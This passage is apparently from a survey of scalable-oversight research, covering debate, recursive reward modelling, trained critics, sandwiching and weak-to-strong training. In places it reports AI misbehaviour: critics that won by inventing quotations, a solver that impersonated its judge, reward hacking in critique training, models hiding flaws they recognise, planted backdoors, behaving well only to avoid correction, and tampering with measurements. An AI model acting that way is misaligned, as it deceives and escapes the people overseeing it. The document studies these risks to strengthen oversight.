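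After the debate, people in the main group were right 57.6% of the time, far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues found. The newer study's debates had no verified quotations, so a participant who doubted a statement about mirror life had nothing to check it against. Confidence was also less informative. Among verdicts in which people were at least 75% confident, accuracy was 94% in Khan and colleagues' study and 74% in the newer one.

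Model judges had mixed results:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The small Gemma model ended up choosing between two claims no better than chance, even though one debater always defended the true one.

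The researchers also told some model judges to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy barely changed overall, but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had been given a false belief. These results are weaker evidence about how models handle mistakes than those in the table, because a model that keeps to a false belief may just be following its instructions.

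### Which results hold up

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single factor can explain why they disagree.

| Experiment | Text hidden from the judge | Who chose the sides | Debaters | Judges | Benefit of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, both experiments | No | Researchers | People | People | None |
| Michael and colleagues | Yes | Researchers | People or GPT-4 | People | 10 points over consultancy with people, none with GPT-4 |
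| Khan and colleagues | Yes | Researchers | Models, best of 16 arguments | People and models | 10 points over consultancy for people, 22 for models |
| Elasky and colleagues | No | Debaters | Prompted models | Models | 7 to 16 points of macro-F1 for three pairs, none for two |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | Solver, with a critic rewarded for opposing it | Trained models | A model | 2 points at the peak, and little decline afterwards |
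| Carro and colleagues | No | Researchers | Prompted models | People and models | 16 points over people's first answers, mixed for models |

Debate looks most useful when the text is hidden from the judge, but the last three rows show that it can also help when the judge sees everything. It may help for different reasons in the two settings. A good debater can bring the judge evidence from a hidden story, whereas with everything visible, the critic has to point out something the judge missed, and the judge has to check it. This fits the first QuALITY experiment, where workers benefited from quotations but not from arguments.

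Assigning consultants a side exaggerates the benefit of debate over consultancy for some judges. The model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment scored 54% with consultancy, barely better than guessing, partly because half of the consultants were defending a wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues still found gains over open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend, so an easy baseline doesn't fully explain the benefit. However, the benefit disappeared for two of their five pairs.

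Experiments have given less support to the idea that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate verdicts. It was true when researchers picked the best of 16 arguments and the judge could verify quotations. But trained critics learned to win in ways that had little to do with the truth, unless word limits prevented it. Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to 50 words. Critics then won by inventing quotations from the solution and writing in capital letters.

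Rebuttals may help only judges that can't work through a problem themselves. They made no difference to the judges that Elasky and colleagues studied, or to the normal judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. They did help the weakened judge in that experiment, and the solver became nearly as accurate with that judge and a rebuttal as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. Arcadia's judge also gave its verdicts without reasoning, and rebuttals improved the solutions to programming problems and grid puzzles but made formal mathematical proofs worse.

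The most consistent finding is that a persuasive adviser with no opponent tends to mislead the judge. Judges did worse with skilled human consultants than with GPT-4, and they also did worse when Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive consultants. In Kenton and colleagues' training, a solver with no critic learned to impersonate the judge. The pattern appears with human and model judges, with hidden and visible tasks, and with assigned and freely chosen answers. One exception is that selecting the solutions Arcadia's judge preferred made answers to grid puzzles about 20 points more accurate. Still, the evidence against relying on one persuasive model is stronger than the evidence that debate fixes the problem.

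None of these experiments had people judge models trained to debate. People in Khan and colleagues' study saw arguments selected for persuasiveness, and those in Carro and colleagues' study saw debates between prompted models. A person might dismiss a critique written in capital letters, but a critic trained against human judges would have learned to write something else.

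## Recursive reward modelling and trained critics

A critic trained for debate earns its reward by getting an answer rejected. In recursive reward modelling, people reward a model for helping them evaluate something, and then use its help to train the next model. Leike and colleagues proposed the procedure in 2018:

1. People judge a task they can evaluate unaided. Developers train a reward model on the judgments and use it to train an agent, A₁.
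2. People evaluate a harder task with A₁'s help. Their judgments produce a second reward model, which the developers use to train A₂.
3. A₂ helps people evaluate a task that is harder still, and so on.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of training an agent to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take people far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and people can train an assistant to do it with reward modelling too.

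### Three rounds on the Syme question

Suppose the judges have three minutes for each question about Syme's story.

In the first round, a model receives a claim about the story, lists the relevant passages, and flags any quotation that is not in the text. A judge can check this quickly with a text search. Training on these judgments produces A₁.

In the second round, a new model must explain why Syme accepted the mission with Tate and defend its answer. It picks (D), that he leapt at an adventure, and invents a quotation to support it. A₁ flags the quotation and points to a line in which Syme thinks about what he could gain. A judge who would have accepted (D) now rates the answer poorly. Training on many such judgments produces A₂, which answers questions about stories well.

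In the third round, the judges evaluate long essays about whole collections of stories and ask A₂ whether each claim is right.

In amplification, the person would split the question about Syme, and the model would learn to imitate the combined answer. Here the person splits only the evaluation, and A₂ can reach its answer in any way that earns a reward. A model that imitates a team can't be expected to do much better than the team. Learning from rewards may lead a model to solutions no human would have suggested, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that Leike and colleagues mention, but it also lets the model find answers that only look good.

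The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If the assistants check a novel's plot and grammar but not whether it copies another book, training does nothing to discourage copying. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another point out what the list omits.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

The procedure is based on the premise that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for yes-or-no questions, and the four-option Syme question has the same problem. To check that (B) is correct, a judge must find out why Syme accepted the mission, which is the original task. The premise becomes plausible again if the model must also explain its answer, because the judge can check the explanation.

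Jan Leike later defended the premise in an essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argues that sports fans can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. He also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, where separate committees reviewed the same papers. A paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and agreement doesn't show that the decisions were right.

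Leike also gives exceptions, where checking work is harder than doing it. Signing your name is easier than telling whether someone forged it. Work designed to fool the evaluator may also be much harder to check. A malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would approve the code. If suspicious code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

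Recursion also needs the help to be easier to judge than the original work. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where judging could become circular. Judging a plan for climate change may require answers to economic questions, and judging those answers may require predictions about the climate.

### Critics of summaries and code

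Researchers have mostly built systems with a single assistant, a critic. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models both to write short summaries on a given topic and to criticise them. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

Labellers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either unaided or with eight of the model's critiques. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others, including versions with a deliberately misleading flaw.

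| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labellers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Planted flaws that labellers found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid, in misleading summaries | 73% | 71% |

Labellers found about 50% more flaws with the model's help, though most of the additional ones were minor. The last row suggests that they didn't just accept whatever the model wrote. But even with this help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that took people at most about ten minutes.

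Two years later, another OpenAI team tried critics on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of each altered program. The researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, with RLHF. To produce a final critique, they generated 28 candidates and chose one by its reward-model score plus a bonus for each problem it raised.

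CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also raised many more false alarms than people did, reporting imaginary bugs and trivial problems. Models that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, but still more than people without help.

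McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When second reviewers checked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave only 6% a substantially lower rating. The comparison favours the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

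On the hardest test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition programming problem was correct, without running either, and the critic's help made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, since they had sampled many attempts to get a correct solution but only one critique of each solution.

Neither team trained a model on the assisted judgments, so neither completed the second step of the 2018 procedure. McAleese and colleagues called critique "only the first step" of recursive reward modelling. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but warned that critics could introduce consistent errors.

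Both studies also give some reason to doubt that people can easily judge the help they get. In the first, labellers agreed around 75% of the time about which of two critiques was better, no more often than they agreed about the summaries. In the second, contractors often disagreed about critiques of ordinary code, but agreed much more when they knew of an inserted bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. This reliance on known bugs is awkward for recursion, because the later levels are meant for problems where nobody knows the flaw in advance.

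### Flaws a model recognises but doesn't state

A critic might also fail to mention a flaw it can detect. To test for this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw. The other used its written critiques, with people judging how serious each flaw was. If the estimates lead to better choices, they must reflect something the critiques leave out.

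The estimates led to better choices of summaries than the critiques did, and the gap was no smaller for larger models. On simpler tasks, the estimates worked better for a logic puzzle, and the critiques worked better for addition and reading comprehension. Leike found the gap "surprisingly small" but was worried that it didn't shrink with scale. Part of the gap may be harmless, because a model could recognise the writing style of a careless labeller without having noticed any particular flaw.

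McAleese and colleagues found that such estimates can also miss flaws that a critic catches. They trained separate models to detect inserted bugs. In the 10% of cases where the best of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. An estimate therefore isn't an upper limit on the flaws a model can find, and a small gap doesn't prove that the model has reported everything.

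### Training a strong model on a weak critic's comments

More recent work uses critiques directly in training, and reward hacking has appeared again. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes rewarding a critic for writing critiques that resemble human ones. When the reward counted how many of the human's points the critic covered, the critic produced far too many points. A stricter measure worked for longer, but eventually the critic kept repeating the same point. *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts general criteria from human critiques and uses them to grade a critic's reasoning on examples that have no human critique. It reports consistent gains on seven tests of reward models.

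A reward based on correct answers doesn't guarantee fast learning either. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading an AI judge to the right verdict, and the critic improved only slowly.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (June 2026), Jin, Li and colleagues tested whether a critic can be useful when it is much weaker than the model it criticises. The critic only has to suggest a direction, such as checking a missing condition. In their first test, which involved no training, a strong model answered, a weak one commented, and the strong one revised its answer.

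| Test | Correct on one attempt, alone → with critique | Solved at least once in 16 attempts, alone → with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 50.5% → 52.0% | 83.8% → 90.4% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 61.6% → 72.1% | 77.8% → 90.8% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 71.7% → 75.0% | 86.7% → 90.0% |

The first two rows pair a 3.8-billion-parameter critic with a 14-billion-parameter model, and the third pairs a 1.7-billion-parameter critic with an 8-billion-parameter model. The last column overstates the practical benefit, since someone would need to know which of the 16 attempts was right.

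The researchers also reused critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. With these, the science score over 16 attempts fell to 83.3%, slightly below the score without critiques. But the instruction-following score was still 88.0%, so most of the gain there probably came from the chance to revise rather than from good advice.

They then trained the strong model so that it would no longer need the critic:

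1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak critic comments on each.
2. The strong model revises its answers. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
3. The model learns to assign the same probabilities to each word without seeing the critique as it does when it sees it.
4. The process repeats with new answers and new critiques.

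Average accuracy on instruction-following rose from 61.6% to a best of 68.7% and was still there at the end of training. On science questions, a 4-billion-parameter model with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic went from 38.2% to a best of 42.7%, but finished at 39.3%. That test had only 121 questions, and using the same questions to pick the best point in training makes the gain look larger.

The main limitation for scalable oversight is step 2, which filters out bad critiques using correct answers that developers would not have if nobody could check the work. The training experiments also did not include a run in which the model revised its answers without a critic, so they cannot show how much the comments contributed.

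### Critics of critics

Saunders and colleagues suggested "critiquers of critiquers" as a later step. The closest thing to this in a full training process comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs and two more to check the work:

1. Experts scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and predict its score, with a reward of 1 − |predicted score − expert score|.
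2. The verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaw. So experts also scored the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" to predict those scores. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score.
3. The verifier became the reward model for training the proof writer.
4. As the proofs became harder, the verifier's analyses helped experts find flaws, and the new labels improved the verifier. In the last two rounds, the verifier and meta-verifier labelled the proofs without experts.

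The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in its scores. But the meta-verifier supplied those quality ratings, so the increase partly shows that the verifier learned to write analyses the meta-verifier rates highly. Better evidence is that the finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to experts who checked its proofs.

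This goes further than the OpenAI studies because the critics' judgments trained the model that did the work. However, the meta-verifier learned directly from experts, who could evaluate proofs and analyses without it. OpenAI's book-summarising project also had several levels, but the task was of the same kind at every level. Nobody appears to have published an experiment with the full recursion, in which A₁ helps people train A₂ on a task they couldn't judge alone, and A₂ then helps them train A₃ on a harder one.

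Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested higher levels of critique without training any models. Each participant either answered exam questions, compared two answers, compared two critiques of answers, or compared two critiques of critiques. At every level, participants had to give their own final answer. In some experiments, Qwen2.5 models wrote everything the participants compared.

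| Exam and source of the material | Answering alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, people | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| Mathematics, people | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Harder mathematics, 7B model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Harder mathematics, 72B model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| Harder English, 7B model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
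| Harder English, 72B model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The gains in the first two rows may not be due to recursion alone, because each higher level also draws on more people's work. On the mathematics exam, a majority vote among seven people who answered independently was right 85.9% of the time. A vote among three critiques of critiques reached 91.2%, and the third level beat that by fewer than two of the 64 questions. When models supplied the material, the first critique helped a great deal, but the third level lowered accuracy in three of four cases.

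### An error in the first reward model

Suppose the judges in the first round on Syme's story check the passages that A₁ lists but rarely notice what it leaves out. The first reward model then gives one-sided lists full marks. In the second round, A₁ lists only passages that support (D), the judge approves the answer, and A₂ learns to give similar answers. In the third round, the judge asks A₂ about an essay that describes Syme as an aimless adventurer, and A₂ confirms the description.

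How much damage this does depends on whether errors shrink or grow between levels. As an illustration with invented numbers, let each level make new mistakes in 5% of its judgments and also turn every mistake at the level below into *m* mistakes of its own:

error at level k = 5% + m × (error at level k − 1)

| m | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Part of level 3 due to the first reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
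| 0.5 | 5% | 7.5% | 8.75% | 1.25 points |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 35% | 20 points |

If *m* is 0.5, the error never exceeds 10%, however many levels there are. But *m* could easily be greater than 1, because training favours whatever the evaluation wrongly approves. A blind spot that affects few answers at first may affect many once A₂ has learned to exploit it.

Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate. They suggested reducing errors by using several agents at each level or training agents to look for mistakes. They also recommended collecting new human feedback throughout training, since earlier agents had learned to exploit reward models that no longer changed. They argued that if each level kept errors within a fixed bound, one could show, much as in a proof by induction, that the whole hierarchy was aligned.

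Using several agents helps only if they make different mistakes. Wen, Lou and colleagues gave small models pairs of answers or critiques on hard questions. When both were wrong, Gemma 2 9B recovered the right answer 13.6% of the time at the first level, 4.8% at the second and 2.7% at the third. These models had no special training as critics, and DeepSeek had better results with models that did. Its system accepted a reported flaw only if most of several meta-checks confirmed it, and the automatic labels agreed well with experts. But the system was tested on mathematics, a favourable case because experts were available to check the labels.

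People at the top of the hierarchy may not stop an error either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people research GPT-4's answers online, some with the model's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, and the guidance gave no overall advantage. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) calculates how often a whole chain of oversight succeeds, where each successfully overseen model oversees the next. At a gap of 400 rating points, the success rate is between 9.4% and 51.7%, depending on which of four games is used to model oversight.

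Leike later answered that recursive reward modelling "won't scale indefinitely" and doesn't need to. It only has to work long enough to supervise AI systems that do alignment research and could then produce better methods. A short chain would limit how far errors could grow. But Leike noted that this research would need especially close checking, because it would influence how developers build the next generation of AI, and a system seeking power could use the research to gain it.

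## Testing non-experts against experts (sandwiching)

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all need someone who knows less than the model to judge its work correctly. Sandwiching tests whether non-experts succeed at this. They supervise the model on a task it can do better than they can, and experts who can do the task better than the model check the result.

When Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021, her example was asking GPT-3 for health advice. The model had been trained on far more medical text than the people who answer health questions on Reddit have read, but it tended to write like a random internet user. Cotra wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 could get the best advice it could give, and how they could tell that they had it.

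Cotra proposed training a model with feedback from experts, then trying to match the result with feedback from people who lack the expertise. For example, people who barely know French might train a model to translate it. She deliberately excluded experts from the second step, although a company that wanted a good product would hire them, because the exercise is practice for a time when no person is expert enough.

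She conceded that this wouldn't directly address a model that behaves well in training only to avoid correction. She hoped that milder forms of such behaviour would appear first, while models were still too weak to do great harm, and that researchers who worked this way would be well placed to study them.

### The rules

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design with three parties:

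- The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but lack some knowledge or skill they would need to do it reliably or to check the model's work.
- The model has most of that knowledge or skill, but doesn't reliably use it as people want.
- The experts can judge the work properly.

The non-experts may use any method they like, including help from the model, but they can't get help from the experts or use anything experts have already written. In the health example, they couldn't open a medical textbook.

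Bowman and colleagues call a model misaligned on a task if it is capable of the task but does badly when simply asked to do it. They count a model as capable if a modest intervention, such as some further training on good examples, would make it perform well.

The experiment then runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it does the task well. The experts then compare the result with a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again. Finally, they judge whether any method of that kind is good enough and, if not, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do.

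Suppose the non-experts have three minutes for each story like Syme's. They can question the model, search the text or have two copies debate, but they can't ask anyone who has read the whole story. They train the model until they trust it. Careful readers then find that its answer is wrong, because Syme wanted a reward (B), not an adventure (D). The non-experts stopped the inner loop too early, and only the outer loop could reveal that. The goal is a method dependable enough for the inner loop to succeed on the first attempt, because nobody could run the outer loop for a model that surpassed every expert.

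### Ten people and a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version of sandwiching in which participants just talked with an assistant, a 52-billion-parameter language model trained with RLHF to be helpful. They hired ten people through the data-labelling company Surge AI and assigned five to each of two tasks. One was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level, and the other was QuALITY with a five-minute limit.

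Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant's help and then another 100 alone. They could reset the conversation at any time to clear what the assistant had said, then cross-examine it. They also rated their confidence in each answer.

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
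| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, answers combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people with the assistant scored about ten points higher than the best model condition. Each condition had only 100 questions, so chance in the selection of questions could move these scores by several points, but it is unlikely to explain the whole improvement over people working alone.

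According to their notes, participants learned on MMLU to trust the assistant's facts and distrust its arithmetic. Some turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between, to check whether its answers were consistent. On QuALITY, they asked the assistant for a quotation and looked for it in the story. Even a paraphrase could help, because it often contained an unusual term, such as "radium gun", that they could search for.

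They also became too confident. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the four people's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%. If that confidence had been accurate, about one of the 84 answers would have been wrong, but only 81% were right, which leaves about 16 mistakes. Part of the problem may be that the researchers combined the answers by multiplying the four people's probabilities. This treats the answers as independent, although all four people had questioned the same assistant. But individuals' confidence also matched their accuracy less well on MMLU with the assistant than without it. On QuALITY it matched better with the assistant, perhaps because people could check a claim against the story.

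### What the simplifications cost

The participants saw the correct answer after every question. They seem to have learned little from this, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. The more serious problem is that nobody had to decide, without seeing the correct answers, whether the method had become reliable. That decision ends the inner loop, and people who are 99% sure of answers that are right 81% of the time would probably end it too soon.

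The experiment used existing answer keys in place of experts. This made it cheap, but restricted the tasks to multiple choice and removed the comparison with a model trained under expert supervision. The experts' 90% on MMLU is the test creators' estimate of what a committee of experts would score, not a measured result.

The researchers also did not train the model further. They argued that success in conversation is nearly as good as success in training, because a developer could train the model on the answers the people and the assistant produced together. That depends on how good the answers are. Even if a developer kept only the most confident MMLU answers, about one in five of them would be wrong.

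Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each task because those two people knew too much to count as non-experts. Working alone, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY. Each did better without the assistant than the other four did with it, even after the researchers combined the four people's answers. The exclusions fit the design, which needs people who know less than the model. But the researchers decided on them after seeing the scores, and they acknowledged that excluding both people made it harder to observe cases where the assistant fails to help.

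### Knowing better than the model, or knowing other things

Bowman and colleagues assumed that the assistant had knowledge it didn't show in its own answers. As evidence, they pointed out that people using the assistant scored higher than the assistant did alone. But those people may have supplied some of the missing knowledge themselves.

If people and the model made unrelated mistakes on MMLU, at least one of them would be right on about 85% of the questions (1 − 0.428 × 0.344). Someone who answered the questions they knew and copied the assistant on the rest could therefore do very well without ever catching it in an error. Recchia and colleagues found some signs of this in a reanalysis of the data. On MMLU, people sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and a second dataset from the same researchers had the same pattern. This evidence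 is only suggestive, because harder questions would also produce longer conversations and more mistakes. On QuALITY there was no such relationship.

To make this strategy less useful, Recchia and colleagues ran a new experiment on subjects few people know about: surgery, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, first alone and then after talking to a GPT-3.5 model. The researchers chose questions so that the model, asked directly, got exactly three of the four right. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% with the model, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers.

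A little algebra shows what it takes to beat copying. Let *a* be the model's own accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that people correct, and *s* the share of its right answers that people spoil. Then

joint accuracy = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

and this is higher than *a* only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). With a model that is right 75% of the time, people have to be three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The participants corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, or 37.5%. Their overall score implies that they spoiled about 18% of the right ones, so their ratio was only about 2.

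Even the 37.5% overstates how well people did, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model argued for the right answer this time. In 40, people noticed the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. They corrected more of its mistakes than the other half did and scored 73%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the model's 75%. The other half scored 69%, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit from the arguments.

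In their second study, where people researched GPT-4's answers online, Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who had a search engine but no AI. These ten scored 73%, about the same as those who saw the model's answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that sandwiching experiments should also test whether non-experts do better with a model than they do with only a search engine.

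### Questions that a search engine can't answer

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues, including Bowman, built GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, for experiments of this kind. They wanted questions that experts could answer and other capable people could not, however long they searched. LabIndex, a website that tracks benchmark results, gives the scores. People with or pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% with unrestricted use of the web, compared with 25% for guessing. The best version of GPT-4 that Rein and colleagues tested scored 39%, which put it between the two groups.

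This is a better test of missing expertise than timed QuALITY, or than MMLU, where people may happen to know the answer. Its weakness is at the expert end, because experts disagree with the official answer on a third of the questions, which makes it harder to be sure those answers are right.

GPQA soon became much better known as a test of what models can do by themselves. Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, and readers often compare these with the wrong human figure. For example, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives the 65% and 34% in its description of the Diamond questions. LabIndex lists the experts' score on Diamond as 81.3%, but that is also an imperfect baseline, since questions were selected partly because experts had answered them correctly.

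Models have passed both figures. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page last updated on 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 95.45%, and two other models are within a percentage point of it. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* says GPQA stopped distinguishing between the best models in the winter of 2025, about two years after its creation, and considers that an impressively long time.

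### When the model passes the experts

A score of 95.45% means 189 right answers out of 198. LabIndex cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that about 8% of the questions may be faulty, which is about 16 questions and more than the nine the model missed. When a model and an expert disagree, the expert may be the one who is mistaken, so experts can no longer reliably judge the results in the outer loop.

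The inner loop also stops being informative. At 95.45%, a/(1 − a) is 21, so non-experts would have to be 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one just to match the model's score. If they did as well as Recchia and colleagues' participants, they would correct three or four of the nine mistakes and spoil more than 30 right answers, for a score of about 80%. They would score best by accepting all the model's answers. Oversight exists to avoid that policy, because a model's accuracy on exam questions doesn't guarantee that it will be honest about anything else.

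Researchers can look for harder questions, but those become outdated too. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-checked questions, was meant to be the final academic test of its kind. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it as a legacy evaluation, along with GPQA Diamond, and uses a later version of the exam in its main index. Fewer people can also act as experts when the questions are harder.

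Researchers could also keep using an older model. GPT-4 still scores between GPQA's non-experts and experts, as it did in 2023. But an older model is less able to help or mislead a non-expert, so a success with it may not carry over to newer models.

Cotra expected models to surpass the experts eventually and suggested three ways to check the results when they did, using the example of a model that picks stocks better than any hedge-fund analyst. Researchers could give analysts and ordinary people the same assistance, train one model on each group's feedback, and see whether the two models behave alike. They could also wait a year and compare the trained model with one that learned from actual prices. Or they could develop tools for looking inside the model, practising first on AlphaGo Zero to see whether professional Go players learned anything new from it. She thought relying on outcomes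 alone would be frightening, since an advanced system might tamper with whatever people use to measure them.

She also argued that the problem might be smaller than it looks. If a method never draws on the experts' knowledge and works in many fields with people of differing ability, there is no particular reason for it to fail when the model goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. This is a reasonable argument about a small step, unless the method depends on a weakness that better models lose. For example, Recchia and colleagues' participants often succeeded by catching the model in a contradiction, which the researchers warn would fail against a model whose false beliefs are consistent or one that deceives competently.

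### No full study yet

A full sandwiching study would have non-expert people who train a model without any help from experts, and experts who judge it only at the end. The number of such studies published from 2024 to 2026 appears to be zero. Several come close in one respect or another:

| Study | Non-experts | Did the model get further training? | Who or what checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
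| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | 8 people, after exclusions | No | Answer key |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2025, first study | 192 people | No | Answer key |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | A weaker model | Yes | Answer key |
| *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, 2026 | Mostly a simulated user | Yes | Mostly another model |

The studies with real non-experts didn't train the model on their judgments, and neither did the debate experiments with human judges. The studies that did train a model used hardly any people.

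Recchia and colleagues tried to transfer their best participants' methods to models. They gave GPT-3.5 one participant's conversation at a time and told it to imitate that person's questioning on new questions. The best conversation raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. That participant had mostly kept the conversation going long enough for the model to re-examine its answer, which is useful but isn't a new way to evaluate the model's claims. They also trained GPT-4o on records of how the two most accurate people in their second study had researched their answers, but it did no better than when asked directly.

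*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* aims to follow the sandwiching design and takes training further than the other studies. The task is to write a detailed specification for a website from a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". For each of 37 test cases, the researchers described a real website to represent what the user wanted, then scored a specification by the share of requirements in that description it met. With GPT-5, the score was 50.3% after ordinary conversation and 67.0% when the system led the user through a tree of small choices.

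They then trained the model that asks the questions. One version of the reward used only the user's reactions, with a penalty whenever the user replied that they didn't care about a question. This non-expert feedback alone raised the average score by less than one point, from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding a reward from an evaluator that could see the hidden description raised it to 55.9%, but using that evaluator breaks the rule that experts take no part until the end.

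The model DeepSeek-R1 played the user in nearly all of this work. It could see the hidden description and was instructed to behave like a non-expert. Another model did most of the scoring. The only human non-expert worked through ten cases, and those specifications also improved as the conversation went on.

The standard for this task is what the user wants, so a model can't make it obsolete by knowing more than the experts. The same approach wouldn't work for the question of why Syme accepted the mission, because the reader who asks it doesn't have the answer in mind.

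## Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

In weak-to-strong generalization, a supervisor labels examples as well as it can, and a stronger model trains on those labels, mistakes included. The method succeeds if the strong model learns the intended task and performs it better than the supervisor. The supervisor gets no help with labelling, whereas debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all give people help, and the non-experts in a sandwiching experiment can question the model they supervise.

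Burns and colleagues noted that assisted methods usually depend on some special feature of the task, such as being easy to split up or easier to check than to do. Training on weak labels requires neither. They called the two approaches "complementary". A developer could use both by giving people assistance while they label data, then hoping the model generalises beyond their labels.

### The set-up and the formula

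In the 2023 experiments, a small language model took the place of the human supervisor:

1. The researchers split a dataset in half and trained the small model on the correct labels for one half. Its accuracy on new questions is the weak performance.
2. The small model labelled the other half, and a large model trained on those labels. The large model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
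3. Another copy of the large model trained on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task.

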